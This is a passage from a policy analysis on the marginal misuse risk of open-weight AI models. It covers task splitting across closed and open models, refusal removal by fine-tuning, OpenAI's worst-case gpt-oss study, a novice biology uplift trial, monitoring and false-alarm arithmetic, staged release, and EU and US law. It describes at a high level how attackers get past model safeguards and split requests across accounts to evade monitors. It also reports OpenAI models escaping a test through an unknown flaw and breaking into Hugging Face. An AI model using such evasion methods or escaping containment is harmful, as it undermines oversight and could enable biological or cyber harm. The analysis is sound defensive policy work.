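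| Old open-weight model | New open-weight | 4% | 48% | 44 points |
| Old open-weight model and closed model | New open-weight | 72% | 72% | 0 points |

The closed model adds 68 points when an attacker can pair it with the old open-weight model, even though it never gives a harmful answer and a test of it alone would measure zero risk. The experiments on splitting tasks and on elicitation attacks showed that this effect occurs with real models, but they didn't measure how large it is for current ones.

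The new open-weight model adds 44 percentage points to the chance of success or nothing, depending on whether the closed model is available to attackers. On release day, its developer could truthfully say that it makes no difference, because attackers can already get the hard part from the closed model. But the closed model's provider might later learn to recognise split tasks and cut those users off. The chance of success would then fall back to 4% without the new open-weight model, but only to 48% with it, and the developer couldn't take the release back. An estimate of how much danger an open-weight model adds therefore has to consider how the alternatives might change, as well as what they are now.

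Marginal risk can also be negative. If a new model helps defenders find and fix flaws faster than it helps attackers exploit them, $R$ falls. A study that measures only what an attacker could do will miss this reduction.

### Many small additions

A marginal test compares each release with the models available at the time, including those that recently passed the same test. Suppose a rule allows any release that adds no more than $\epsilon$. If $\Delta_i$ is the risk added by release number $i$, then after $n$ releases

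$$R_n - R_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Delta_i \le n\epsilon.$$

If each release may raise an attacker's chance of success by up to two percentage points, twenty releases could raise it from 4% to 44% while every developer followed the rule. Wallace and colleagues, whose study of gpt-oss relies partly on marginal risk, advise developers to consider absolute risk too, because a series of open-weight releases could reach a dangerous level even if no single release adds much risk.

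An absolute limit stays the same when the baseline changes, but it may require the developer of the twentieth model to withhold it over a difference of two points, after nineteen others have released theirs. Withholding it would prevent only those two points of added risk, and only until somebody else released a similar model.

If two developers plan to publish equivalent models in the same month, each can correctly argue that its own model adds no risk because the other's will be out anyway. Yet if both held back, they would avoid the whole increase in risk. Marginal risk is therefore a reasonable guide to what one developer's decision changes, but a poor guide for a government or a group of developers that could act together.

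### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI's 5 August 2025 study of gpt-oss-120b is the most detailed published attempt to measure these quantities before a release. Most developers had estimated misuse by measuring how often the released model refused. Wallace and colleagues argued that this tests the wrong model, because an attacker can change the released one, so they modified the model themselves, as an attacker would.

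"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" considers a technically skilled group with millions of dollars' worth of computing that could do a lot of further training but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests, which reduced its refusal rate to nearly zero and preserved its general abilities. They then trained one version, with access to web search, to be as good as possible at biology, and another to be as good as possible at breaking into computer systems.

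OpenAI judged the results against an absolute standard and a marginal one. The absolute standard was the "High" level in its own safety framework. For biology, a model reaches this level if it gives novices enough extra help to create a known biological threat. For the marginal standard, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. It also compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that it had placed below High.

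#### Biology

The fine-tuned model improved substantially on many of the biology tests, partly because it stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. It beat the human expert baseline on long written answers about biological threats but did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness.

On OpenAI's own tests, it scored one point above o3 on one and below o3 on the rest. On four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web search. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models. But when the team compared the released version without web search, on most tests at least one other open-weight model scored at or near its level.

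#### Cybersecurity

Fine-tuning made little difference to hacking ability. The original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Further training raised its score on professional-level puzzles slightly, but within the margin of error, and every version scored below o3. No model succeeded without hints in simulated networks, where a model has to link many steps. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up too soon or misusing tools.

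The team also trained gpt-oss on successful solutions from a more capable internal model, a form of distillation. Neither this nor the other extra methods it tried added more than four percentage points. In the chemistry elicitation attack, by contrast, a stronger model's answers helped a great deal, which suggests that the effect varies by field. Repeated attempts looked more promising. The team estimated that 367 tries per puzzle would raise the success rate to 75%. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay hidden on a live network probably couldn't.

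#### What the study supports

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the fine-tuned models did not reach High capability in either field. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already available from open-weight models. Both findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

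OpenAI was assessing its own product, but it published a harsher test than its competitors. Casper and colleagues found no comparable results in the documentation of the other nine model families they reviewed.

The team maliciously fine-tuned only gpt-oss and compared it with other open-weight models as released, so gpt-oss probably added even less risk than the scores suggest. But the team may also have underestimated the risk, because it used little training data and simple tools, and didn't try to teach the model what was in the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. It also judged marginal risk by test scores alone. Two models with the same score can need different amounts of hardware, and more people can run the one that needs less.

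For biology, the team used a version of o3 without refusals as the baseline, to set an upper limit on what an attacker could get by jailbreaking o3 or splitting up harmful requests. Real attackers would get less, because splitting often fails, as Brown and colleagues found with o3. The comparison therefore understates how much an unguarded open-weight model of similar ability would add. The team also did not test gpt-oss in combination with a closed model, which makes the largest difference in the invented example.

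### What has changed since August 2025

The models in OpenAI's comparison are now outdated. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Moonshot says that Kimi K3 beat the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch, though it still trails the best closed models overall. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since replaced it. Anyone who wants to misuse an open-weight model can now download one much better than gpt-oss, so gpt-oss itself probably adds less risk today than when OpenAI released it. Open-weight models as a whole, however, now allow more misuse than they did then.

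The cybersecurity results are the most outdated. In 2025, no model in the study could get through a simulated network without hints. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reports that by July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and a second model had escaped from a test through a previously unknown flaw and broken into Hugging Face. Both models were OpenAI's, and the company had switched off their safety guardrails for the test. Neither was open-weight, so the break-in isn't evidence of what an open-weight model could do at the time, but it matters how soon open-weight models will catch up.

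#### The lag behind closed models

*Beyond the Binary* cites a 2024 estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Epoch expected the gap to close quickly, and more recent estimates are shorter. Hugging Face's 2026 estimate is two to five months on some tests. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put the lag in cybersecurity at a few months.

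These figures are averages across tests, and an open-weight model can catch up with closed models on coding puzzles well before it catches up on long, messy tasks. The lag is also measured from a closed model's release, and the developer may have had the model for some time before that.

Still, a lag of a few months limits what a closed model's safeguards can achieve. If a closed model reaches a dangerous level of ability in January, perfect safeguards may keep that ability from attackers only until about the spring, when an open-weight model reaches the same level. In July 2025 OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology. If the recent lag estimates held for biology, open-weight models reached similar scores before the middle of 2026. That is an extrapolation, and similar scores wouldn't prove that the open-weight models give novices the same help.

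As the lag shrinks, combining open-weight models with closed ones adds less danger, as in the invented example, and more of the danger comes from what open-weight models can do alone.

### From test scores to people in a laboratory

OpenAI's tests score text that models write, and most of the evidence on combining models also comes from scoring text. Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than without one. The most direct way to measure it is to give a model to some people and not to others, then compare what they can do.

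*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tests as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting all the help available.

The difference nearly disappeared in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The participants attempted tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had an equipped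 laboratory and a list of materials, some of them irrelevant, but no protocols and nobody to ask.

The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completing the three central tasks. Four people with models managed it (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%).

Too few people in either group succeeded to show that the models were useless. The ratio of the success rate with models to the rate without them was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could plausibly have made success much less likely or more than twice as likely. If the true rate without models was 6.6%, the rate with them could plausibly have been between about 2% and 17%.

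Other measures mostly favoured the group with models. In cell culture, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also finished about six days sooner. The model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it should carry less weight than the main outcome. It is still the best summary of the trial, and it suggests that the models probably gave a modest benefit, possibly none, and probably not a fourfold one.

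The participants' records help explain why the gain was so much smaller than on a computer. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for a task that required choosing specific pieces of DNA, they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models asked for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, and watching somebody do a procedure can teach things that correct written instructions leave out.

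The trial used closed models, but it is relevant to open weights because the researchers used them without the providers' safety filters. The result is therefore closer to what an unguarded model of the same ability would offer, although the models may still have refused some requests themselves. The trial's main weakness is that it tested models from mid-2025, which open-weight models have had more than a year to overtake. Better models might fix errors in choosing DNA sequences, but a lack of hands-on practice is harder to fix with text.

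The trial also tested novices working alone for eight weeks. An experienced biologist would need less help with technique and might gain more from advice on a difficult design problem. The participants didn't have to find a laboratory or obtain materials without attracting attention, so their 5% to 7% success rate isn't an estimate of a real attacker's chances.

### The case for keeping dangerous weights closed

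Uncertainty about uplift matters more for open weights, because the developer can't take back a release that turns out to be dangerous. A model can also become more dangerous after release, when somebody finds a better way to fine-tune it, connects it to new tools or trains it on answers from a stronger model. Tests before release can't measure the effect of training on answers from models that don't exist yet.

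Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes the argument from irreversibility in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, published on 27 July 2026. He adds that in biology, attackers may have a large advantage even if defenders have the same model. A capable model might help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. Amodei doesn't propose banning open-weight models. He calls those without dangerous abilities a public good, and says that testing should determine whether a particular model adds risk.

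Providers of closed models can also notice misuse. CBS News reports that Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, banned their accounts and used the findings to improve its safeguards. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, both developers and government testing institutes now treat a major AI-enabled attack as a credible concern. That is a weaker claim than calling an attack likely, but even a small probability of harm on that scale justifies considerable effort to prevent it.

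Guillaume Princen, who heads Anthropic's business outside the United States, said on 14 October 2026 that open models carry more risk "by definition" (Bergen and Mackenzie, *Open-source AI models carry more cybersecurity risks*). He also said that he couldn't speak for open models. Releasing a model's weights may by definition mean losing control of them, but that doesn't determine how much risk the release adds. For example, a weak open-weight model adds almost no risk when stronger ones are already available.

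Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument. It sells access to closed models, was preparing for a stock market listing, and was losing some customers to cheaper open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that closed-model companies stand to gain from scrutiny of open ones. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competition. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to want independent evidence for its risk estimates, but it doesn't affect the argument from irreversibility, which the signatories of an open letter defending open weights also partly accept.

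### The case for open release

The letter came in July 2026, as reports suggested that American officials might restrict the use of Chinese models. Kimi K3 had by then come close to the performance of American frontier models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the original text of 24 July, has 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral and Hugging Face. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including Google and OpenAI, according to Microsoft's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

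The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified copies are hard to trace or reverse. They argue against prohibition mainly for reasons of competition, control and security. Companies that can run their own models don't depend on one supplier and can keep their data in-house. Closed models can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, and if a few providers serve everybody, one provider's failure affects many people.

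The bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% after it moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* Few researchers have measured how much open advanced AI models benefit the whole economy, so *Beyond the Binary* infers the benefit from studies of open science and open-source software. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also argues that open models protect liberty, because having a variety of them makes it harder for a government to control access to information.

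Safety research also depends on open weights. The tampering tests by Hossain and colleagues, the work by Guo and colleagues on how refusals fail, and even the elicitation experiments all required models that researchers could download and alter. But much of this work could use small or older models, so it is a stronger argument for open release in general than for publishing the weights of every frontier model.

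#### Hugging Face's defence

The July attack gave supporters of open weights their best example of open models helping defenders. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), written before the company knew who was responsible, confirms that commercial models' safeguards blocked its investigation. The company then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The work took hours when it would usually have taken days, and neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left the company's systems. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face had already begun reconstructing the attack with open models when the two companies made contact.

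*被OpenAI的AI攻破之后，Hugging Face创始人刊文*, by 鲍, reports that Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, later called for open-weight models to be built specifically for defence and widely installed before the next attack. Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in open models because its business is hosting them, as does Nvidia, which sells the chips they run on.

The example is good evidence that open weights can help a defender when closed models refuse, but weaker evidence that they help defenders more than attackers. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. A provider could have avoided the refusals by giving verified security teams access to a less restricted closed model before the attack, though using it would still have meant sending the stolen credentials to an outside company. The incident does support the letter's claim that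 relying on closed models isn't inherently safe, because the attackers were closed models running without guardrails.

### Where the disagreement lies

The letter compares open weights with open-source software, which many people can inspect and repair. The comparison works well for flaws that hurt the person running the model, such as leaking a company's passwords, because that person wants the repair. It works badly for misuse, because the person running the model is the attacker and has no reason to install a safer version. The signatories also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". The developer of a closed model can wait for a demonstration and then respond, but the developer of an open-weight model can do little by the time a serious harm has been demonstrated.

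Supporters of open weights have a stronger reply based on the short lag. If a comparable model will appear within a few months whatever one American developer does, then keeping that developer's weights closed denies users years of benefits in exchange for a few months of reduced risk. This argument is weaker if the main open-weight developers would all agree to hold back models above some level of danger, and Amodei thinks limited cooperation with China on biological weapons may be possible. The argument also doesn't apply to the first open-weight model to cross such a level, because nobody else has released one.

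The balance between attack and defence probably differs by field. A software company can sometimes repair a flaw within days of finding it, so publishing a model that finds flaws could lower the total risk, at least for organisations that repair their systems promptly. A vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute. The same open-weight model could therefore reduce risk in cybersecurity and increase it in biology, and its developer cannot release the weights for use in only one of those fields.

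## Measures that look beyond a single model

A developer can test its model thoroughly and still misjudge the danger, because users may alter the model after release or combine it with another developer's model. Providers of closed services, sites that distribute models, and companies outside AI that synthesize DNA or maintain software can also reduce that danger.

### Testing what an attacker would have

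Before release, a developer can fine-tune its model for harm and measure what the altered version can do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This covers the case where an open-weight model has lost its refusals. Most research on tampering is about fine-tuning, but Casper and colleagues list other changes that can weaken a model's safeguards, such as merging it with another model, compressing it or deleting some of its weights. They know of no toolkit that covers the full range. Testing also takes time, and *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the European Union's voluntary guide to complying with its AI Act, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

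A tampering test still assumes the attacker uses only the model being tested. A joint test would measure what an attacker can do by combining the new model with the best others. The experiments on task splitting and elicitation attacks suggest how to run one. An open-weight developer could remove its model's refusals and test it alone, then with a strong closed model answering the harmless parts of the task, then after training it on the closed model's answers. A closed provider could run the same test to see how much its model adds to the strongest unguarded open model. It would also need to try another open-weight model as the helper, because if that model helps just as much, the closed model adds little.

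Testing every combination would be impractical, because fifty models make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. A tester could instead choose a few likely partners, but the newest closed model isn't always the most useful to an attacker. In the tests by Brown and colleagues, splitting questions worked much better with Gemini 2.5 Pro than with the newer GPT-5, which refused about half the parts. A sensible selection would therefore include a permissive partner as well as the most capable one.

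Outside testers also face a legal obstacle. Casper and colleagues note that some major open-weight developers don't consistently protect good-faith safety researchers from legal action. Testing several companies' models together makes this problem worse, because each company has its own terms of use.

### Why a safety decision can expire

A test of one model can become out of date when a new model appears that attackers can combine with it. In the invented example, a strong new closed model raised an attacker's chance of success with an old open-weight model from 4% to 72%, even though the old model hadn't changed.

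A developer can leave a margin for such changes. If the measured risk is $R_0$, the highest acceptable risk is $L$, and risk rises by $r$ a month, the decision to release holds for

$$T = \frac{L - R_0}{r}$$

months. With a measured risk of 4%, a limit of 10% and a rise of one percentage point a month, that is six months. The formula is optimistic, because a new partner model can raise the risk suddenly.

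A closed provider can repeat the test after six months and tighten its safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model can repeat it too, but can't withdraw the copies people already have, so it has to judge before release whether the risk will stay acceptable for as long as people use the model. Repeating the test is still worthwhile because the result can inform the developer's next release. It can also warn the provider of a newer closed model that people could combine with the open one, and that provider still controls access to its own model.

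The European code by Samwald and colleagues requires a company to describe the foreseeable conditions under which its safety justification would fail, and to update its report if one of them occurs. The company must also update the report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances (which include the tools it can use) are unchanged.

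That exception could be a problem when models are combined. The developer of an open-weight model might argue that the model hasn't changed, even if a new closed model has made it more dangerous. But the code counts access to other AI models as an affordance, so a regulator could answer that something has changed.

A company can also skip parts of the assessment if its model is no riskier than an earlier "safe reference model". If the earlier model loses that status, the company has six months to find another reference model or complete the parts it skipped.

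### Releasing in stages

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can run the model only on its own servers and look for misuse, giving access first to a small group of vetted testers and then gradually to more people. Moonshot's twelve days of closed access to Kimi K3.1 Pro could have served this purpose. The European code lists initially withholding the weights as one possible safeguard. Casper and colleagues found no mention of staged release in any of the technical reports they examined.

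A developer could also let customers fine-tune the model on its servers before it releases the weights. Casper and colleagues note that the developer would usually not restrict the training data then, because it wants to see realistic misuse. However, an attacker who expects the weights soon can wait for their release.

Some intermediate stages would give users part of a model or a protected version:

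- In split deployment, some of the model's layers run on the user's machine and the rest on the developer's servers. The constant communication slows the model down, and attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions.
- Hardware locking makes a model run only on approved, secure chips. Smaller developers may not be able to afford the equipment.
- Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. Current systems can practically handle models with tens of millions of parameters, tens of thousands of times fewer than Kimi K3.1 Pro has.

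Casper and colleagues expect hardware locking and encryption to be useful for safety only in niche cases. These arrangements aren't open-weight releases, since users can't run the full model independently.

*Beyond the Binary* proposes widening access to a model once it has been shown to be safe, rather than on a set date. This would delay research and commercial use, and a competitor could publish a similar model in the meantime. The paper observes that one company can freely publish the kind of model another considers too dangerous to release.

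### Monitoring patterns across queries and accounts

A closed provider that links a customer's questions can notice a pattern that no single question reveals. This addresses task splitting and, to some extent, the collection of training data. The filter that Brown and colleagues tested on the separate parts of split questions scored 0.60, or 0.76 after training on examples of the attack. Suppose that this score, $A_1$, is the chance that the filter finds a question from a harmful task more suspicious than an innocent one. If the filter's scores follow bell curves of equal width and are independent of each other, adding them up over $k$ questions gives

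$$A_k = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{k}\;\Phi^{-1}(A_1)\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The difference between the two kinds of user grows in proportion to $k$, but the random variation grows only with $\sqrt{k}$.

| Questions linked | Filter that scores 0.60 on one question | Filter that scores 0.76 on one question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 0.81 | 0.99 |

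A mediocre filter could therefore become a good one. The calculation also shows why attackers use many accounts. An attacker who splits twelve questions equally among four accounts lowers the better filter's score from 0.99 to 0.89, unless the provider links the accounts.

Real performance would be worse, because a person's questions aren't independent. A toxicologist may ask about poisons all day, and each question would look suspicious for the same innocent reason, so linking them would make the provider more confident in a false suspicion.

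#### False alarms

Even an accurate system can flag mostly innocent people if misuse is rare. Let $n$ be the number of accounts, $m$ the number engaged in misuse, $d$ the share of those that the system detects and $f$ the share of innocent accounts it wrongly flags. The share of flagged accounts that are really misusing the service is

$$\frac{dm}{dm + f(n-m)}.$$

These invented cases assume that the system detects 90% of misuse:

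| Accounts checked | Accounts misusing the service | False-alarm rate | Misusers flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 100 | 0.1% | 90 | About 10,000 | 1% |
| 10 million | 100 | 0.01% | 90 | About 1,000 | 8% |
| 100,000 that ask about advanced biology | 100 | 0.1% | 90 | About 100 | 47% |

Anthropic claims a false-alarm rate below 0.1% for its defences against distillation. That rate may be acceptable if a flag leads to a human review, but not if it leads straight to a ban. It also can't be assumed to apply to dangerous science, where a legitimate customer may look much more like an attacker. The false-alarm rate doesn't measure how much misuse the system misses.

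Checking only accounts used to ask about advanced biology makes the flags far more reliable, but it puts all the suspicion on biologists. Monitoring also reduces everyone's privacy, since the provider has to keep conversations and link them. It misses anything an attacker does on a privately run open-weight model. As open models improve, an attacker may need only a few answers from the closed model, which leaves less of a pattern to find.

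### Sharing signals between providers

When an attacker splits a task across several closed services, each provider sees only part of it. Providers could share account details, payment information or descriptions of new techniques. Other firms gave Anthropic similar help in tracing some of the distillation campaigns against Claude.

Competition law may discourage companies from cooperating more closely. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, the leading AI developers have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, a legal protection that would let them work together against security threats such as theft and distillation. The think tank supports this protection on the condition that developers using it publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations.

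The proposal would give up a defence against combining models in exchange for more open-weight models, some of which attackers could combine with others. It might still reduce risk if the evaluations included joint tests and the released models were well behind those already available. The Manhattan Institute acknowledges that the models would have to be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones but safe enough to publish, and considers that range narrow.

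Sharing signals also spreads mistakes. If one provider wrongly flags a researcher, that person could lose access to several services at once, with no obvious company to appeal to. Sharing descriptions of attack methods instead of customers' identities would avoid much of this harm but be less useful against someone who opens a new account elsewhere. Neither kind of sharing helps against an attacker who uses only open-weight models.

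### Vetting customers for sensitive help

A closed provider can reserve detailed help with, say, pathogen research for customers whose identity and purpose it has checked. Its general service could then refuse more of the borderline questions that make up a split task, while vetted customers could still get answers. The provider would have to vet defenders before an emergency like the July attack on Hugging Face.

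Vetting favours people with recognised employers. A graduate student, an independent security researcher or a scientist in a country that the provider knows little about may have a good reason to request access but no easy way to prove it. Vetting also misses trusted insiders who misuse their access, and anyone who steals an insider's account.

Vetting users is least effective against elicitation attacks. To stop one like the attack with Llama, a provider would have to vet everyone who asks ordinary chemistry questions, including students, teachers and a large part of industry.

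### Platforms, signatures and records of origin

Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can refuse or remove models that people have altered for harmful purposes, but they cannot remove copies already downloaded. Casper and colleagues report that platforms struggle to identify models that break their rules, and that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. Testing each upload would be expensive, and banning every model without refusals would also remove models that safety researchers and defenders use.

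Licences are also hard to enforce. According to *Beyond the Binary*, Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's open-weight models even though the licence prohibited it.

Digital signatures protect users against secretly altered copies. Microsoft and Nvidia recommend that a company that receives an unsigned model record its integrity as an unresolved risk, according to Help Net Security. They also recommend watching for new variants and newly reported weaknesses, and warn that attackers may read the same reports. These checks protect careful users, but someone who wants a model without safeguards has no reason to insist on a signed original.

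Casper and colleagues describe several ways to trace models that don't depend on the user's cooperation:

| Method | What it could establish | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| A watermark in the weights | Which model a copy came from | Fine-tuning, merging or compression can make it undetectable |
| Comparing weights to infer ancestry | Which released model a derivative comes from | Charting a whole platform would take millions of comparisons; existing methods don't handle merged models |
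| Cryptographic proof of training | Whether a developer really trained the model as it claims | Far too much computing for large models |

A reliable record of model ancestry would let a platform find every known derivative of a model if someone discovered a backdoor in it. Proof of training could confirm that a developer had filtered dangerous subjects out of its data, which outsiders currently have to take on trust. Neither would stop misuse by someone who already has the model. Tracing ancestry is hardest for distilled models, because the student's weights needn't resemble the teacher's.

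### Controls outside AI

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who is buying it. This control doesn't depend on how the buyer learned what to order. Suppose that a biological attack requires a workable plan, the right material and successful laboratory work. If these are independent, the chance of success is

$$P = p_{\text{plan}} \times p_{\text{material}} \times p_{\text{lab}}.$$

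If screening lowers the chance of getting the material from 50% to 5%, $P$ falls by a factor of ten, whether the plan came from a textbook, an altered open-weight model or a combination of models. Screening also means delays and extra checks for legitimate laboratories. It doesn't cover suppliers that don't take part or attacks that need no ordered DNA. Chemical weapons would require separate controls, which are harder to target when the ingredients have common industrial uses.

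Software patching works the same way against cyberattacks. Once a company has repaired a flaw, an attacker can't exploit it there, however capable the attacker's model is. Patching takes staff time and can interrupt services, and it doesn't protect organisations that install updates late or run equipment that nobody maintains. Attackers can also learn from a published repair where the flaw was. As models get faster at finding flaws, defenders will have less time to install each repair.

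The table sets the measures against the main routes to misuse.

| Measure | Who acts | Open model with refusals removed | Task split with a closed model | Open model trained on a closed model's answers | Altered copy passed to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering tests | Open-weight developer | Informs release | No | No | Informs release |
| Joint tests | Developers, outside testers | Informs release | Informs release | Informs release | No |
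| Staged release | Open-weight developer | Delays | Delays | Delays | Delays |
| Monitoring across accounts | Closed provider | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Sharing signals | Closed providers | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Customer vetting | Closed provider | No | Partly | Very little | No |
| Platform rules | Hosting sites | Slightly | No | No | Partly |
| Signatures and records of origin | Developers, platforms, users | No | No | No | Protects users who check |
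| DNA screening | DNA suppliers | Biology only | Biology only | Biology only | Biology only |
| Software patching | Software makers and users | Cyberattacks only | Cyberattacks only | Cyberattacks only | Cyberattacks only |

### What European law requires

The EU AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, including open-weight ones. It adds stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations.

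Free and open-source models have lighter duties, except those with systemic risk. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the exemption also doesn't apply if the developer makes money from the release, for instance by charging for commercial use. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro might disqualify the model, since large resellers need a separate agreement.

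Under the code of practice, safeguards for models with systemic risk should withstand fine-tuning attacks, given how the company plans to distribute the model. Evaluators must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must take measures such as restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model, though for open weights only restriction before release would work.

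The code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply to companies whether or not they sign. The European Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are not on it.

#### Combinations and derivative models

The code comes closer than most rules to covering combinations of models. It lists interactions with other AI models as a possible source of systemic risk, and suggests that companies study what other models on the market can do. If a realistic attacker would use a second model, the requirement to match that attacker's methods arguably means testing the two models together, but the code doesn't explicitly require this. Its stricter duties also don't cover the weaker model in many combinations, because a seven-billion-parameter model is unlikely to count as having systemic risk.

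One provision of the code does compare models directly. A company doesn't have to protect a model's weights from theft if a more capable model is already available for download. This marginal-risk rule makes sense for theft, because a thief would gain little. As open-weight models improve, the rule will exempt more closed models.

Makers of derivative models are mostly exempt from the duties the EU places on model providers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that someone who modifies a model takes on these duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. If the modifier doesn't know how much computing power the original training used, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ calculations for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for others, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers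 of General Purpose AI Models*.

The elicitation attack on Llama 3.3 70B shows how high this threshold is. Meta trained that model on about 15 trillion tokens, and a third of that is about five trillion. The attack's training data from Claude was 9.7 million tokens, roughly 500,000 times less. Removing a model's refusals can take even less data. The Commission chose a high threshold to spare ordinary developers, but the computing power used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much the modification changes the danger.

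### What American law and policy require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations and makes no exception for open weights. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach and comes into force on 1 January 2027.

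California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not contribute materially. A closed model that did the hard part of a split task would probably count as a material contributor, so the law doesn't clearly exclude such cases, but it doesn't require anyone to test for them. The law's revenue threshold also exempts most people who make derivative models from its main duties.

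Federal policy relies on voluntary measures. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets the government examine certain models up to 30 days before release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the White House then planned to exempt open models from this review. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that the review covers closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities, and that open-weight models could be added later if their abilities increase sharply.

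Review before release matters most for open-weight models, though examining closed models first makes some sense because the most advanced abilities usually appear there. A review that selects models by their cyber abilities could also miss one that is dangerous mainly in biology.

In September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, a team to check them, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Its controls apply to each company's own models during training and deployment, so they suit a closed service better than a model that other people deploy.

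A new federal task force is considering whether existing liability laws could hold AI companies responsible for wrongdoing. Its report is due within 120 days of its announcement on 4 October, or by about the start of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Liability would be hard to assign when someone combines a closed model with an open one for misuse, since the closed model gave only harmless answers and the open model's developer may never have known about the user.

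The main federal document on distillation is the September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. It recommends defences to American companies but doesn't require them to adopt any.

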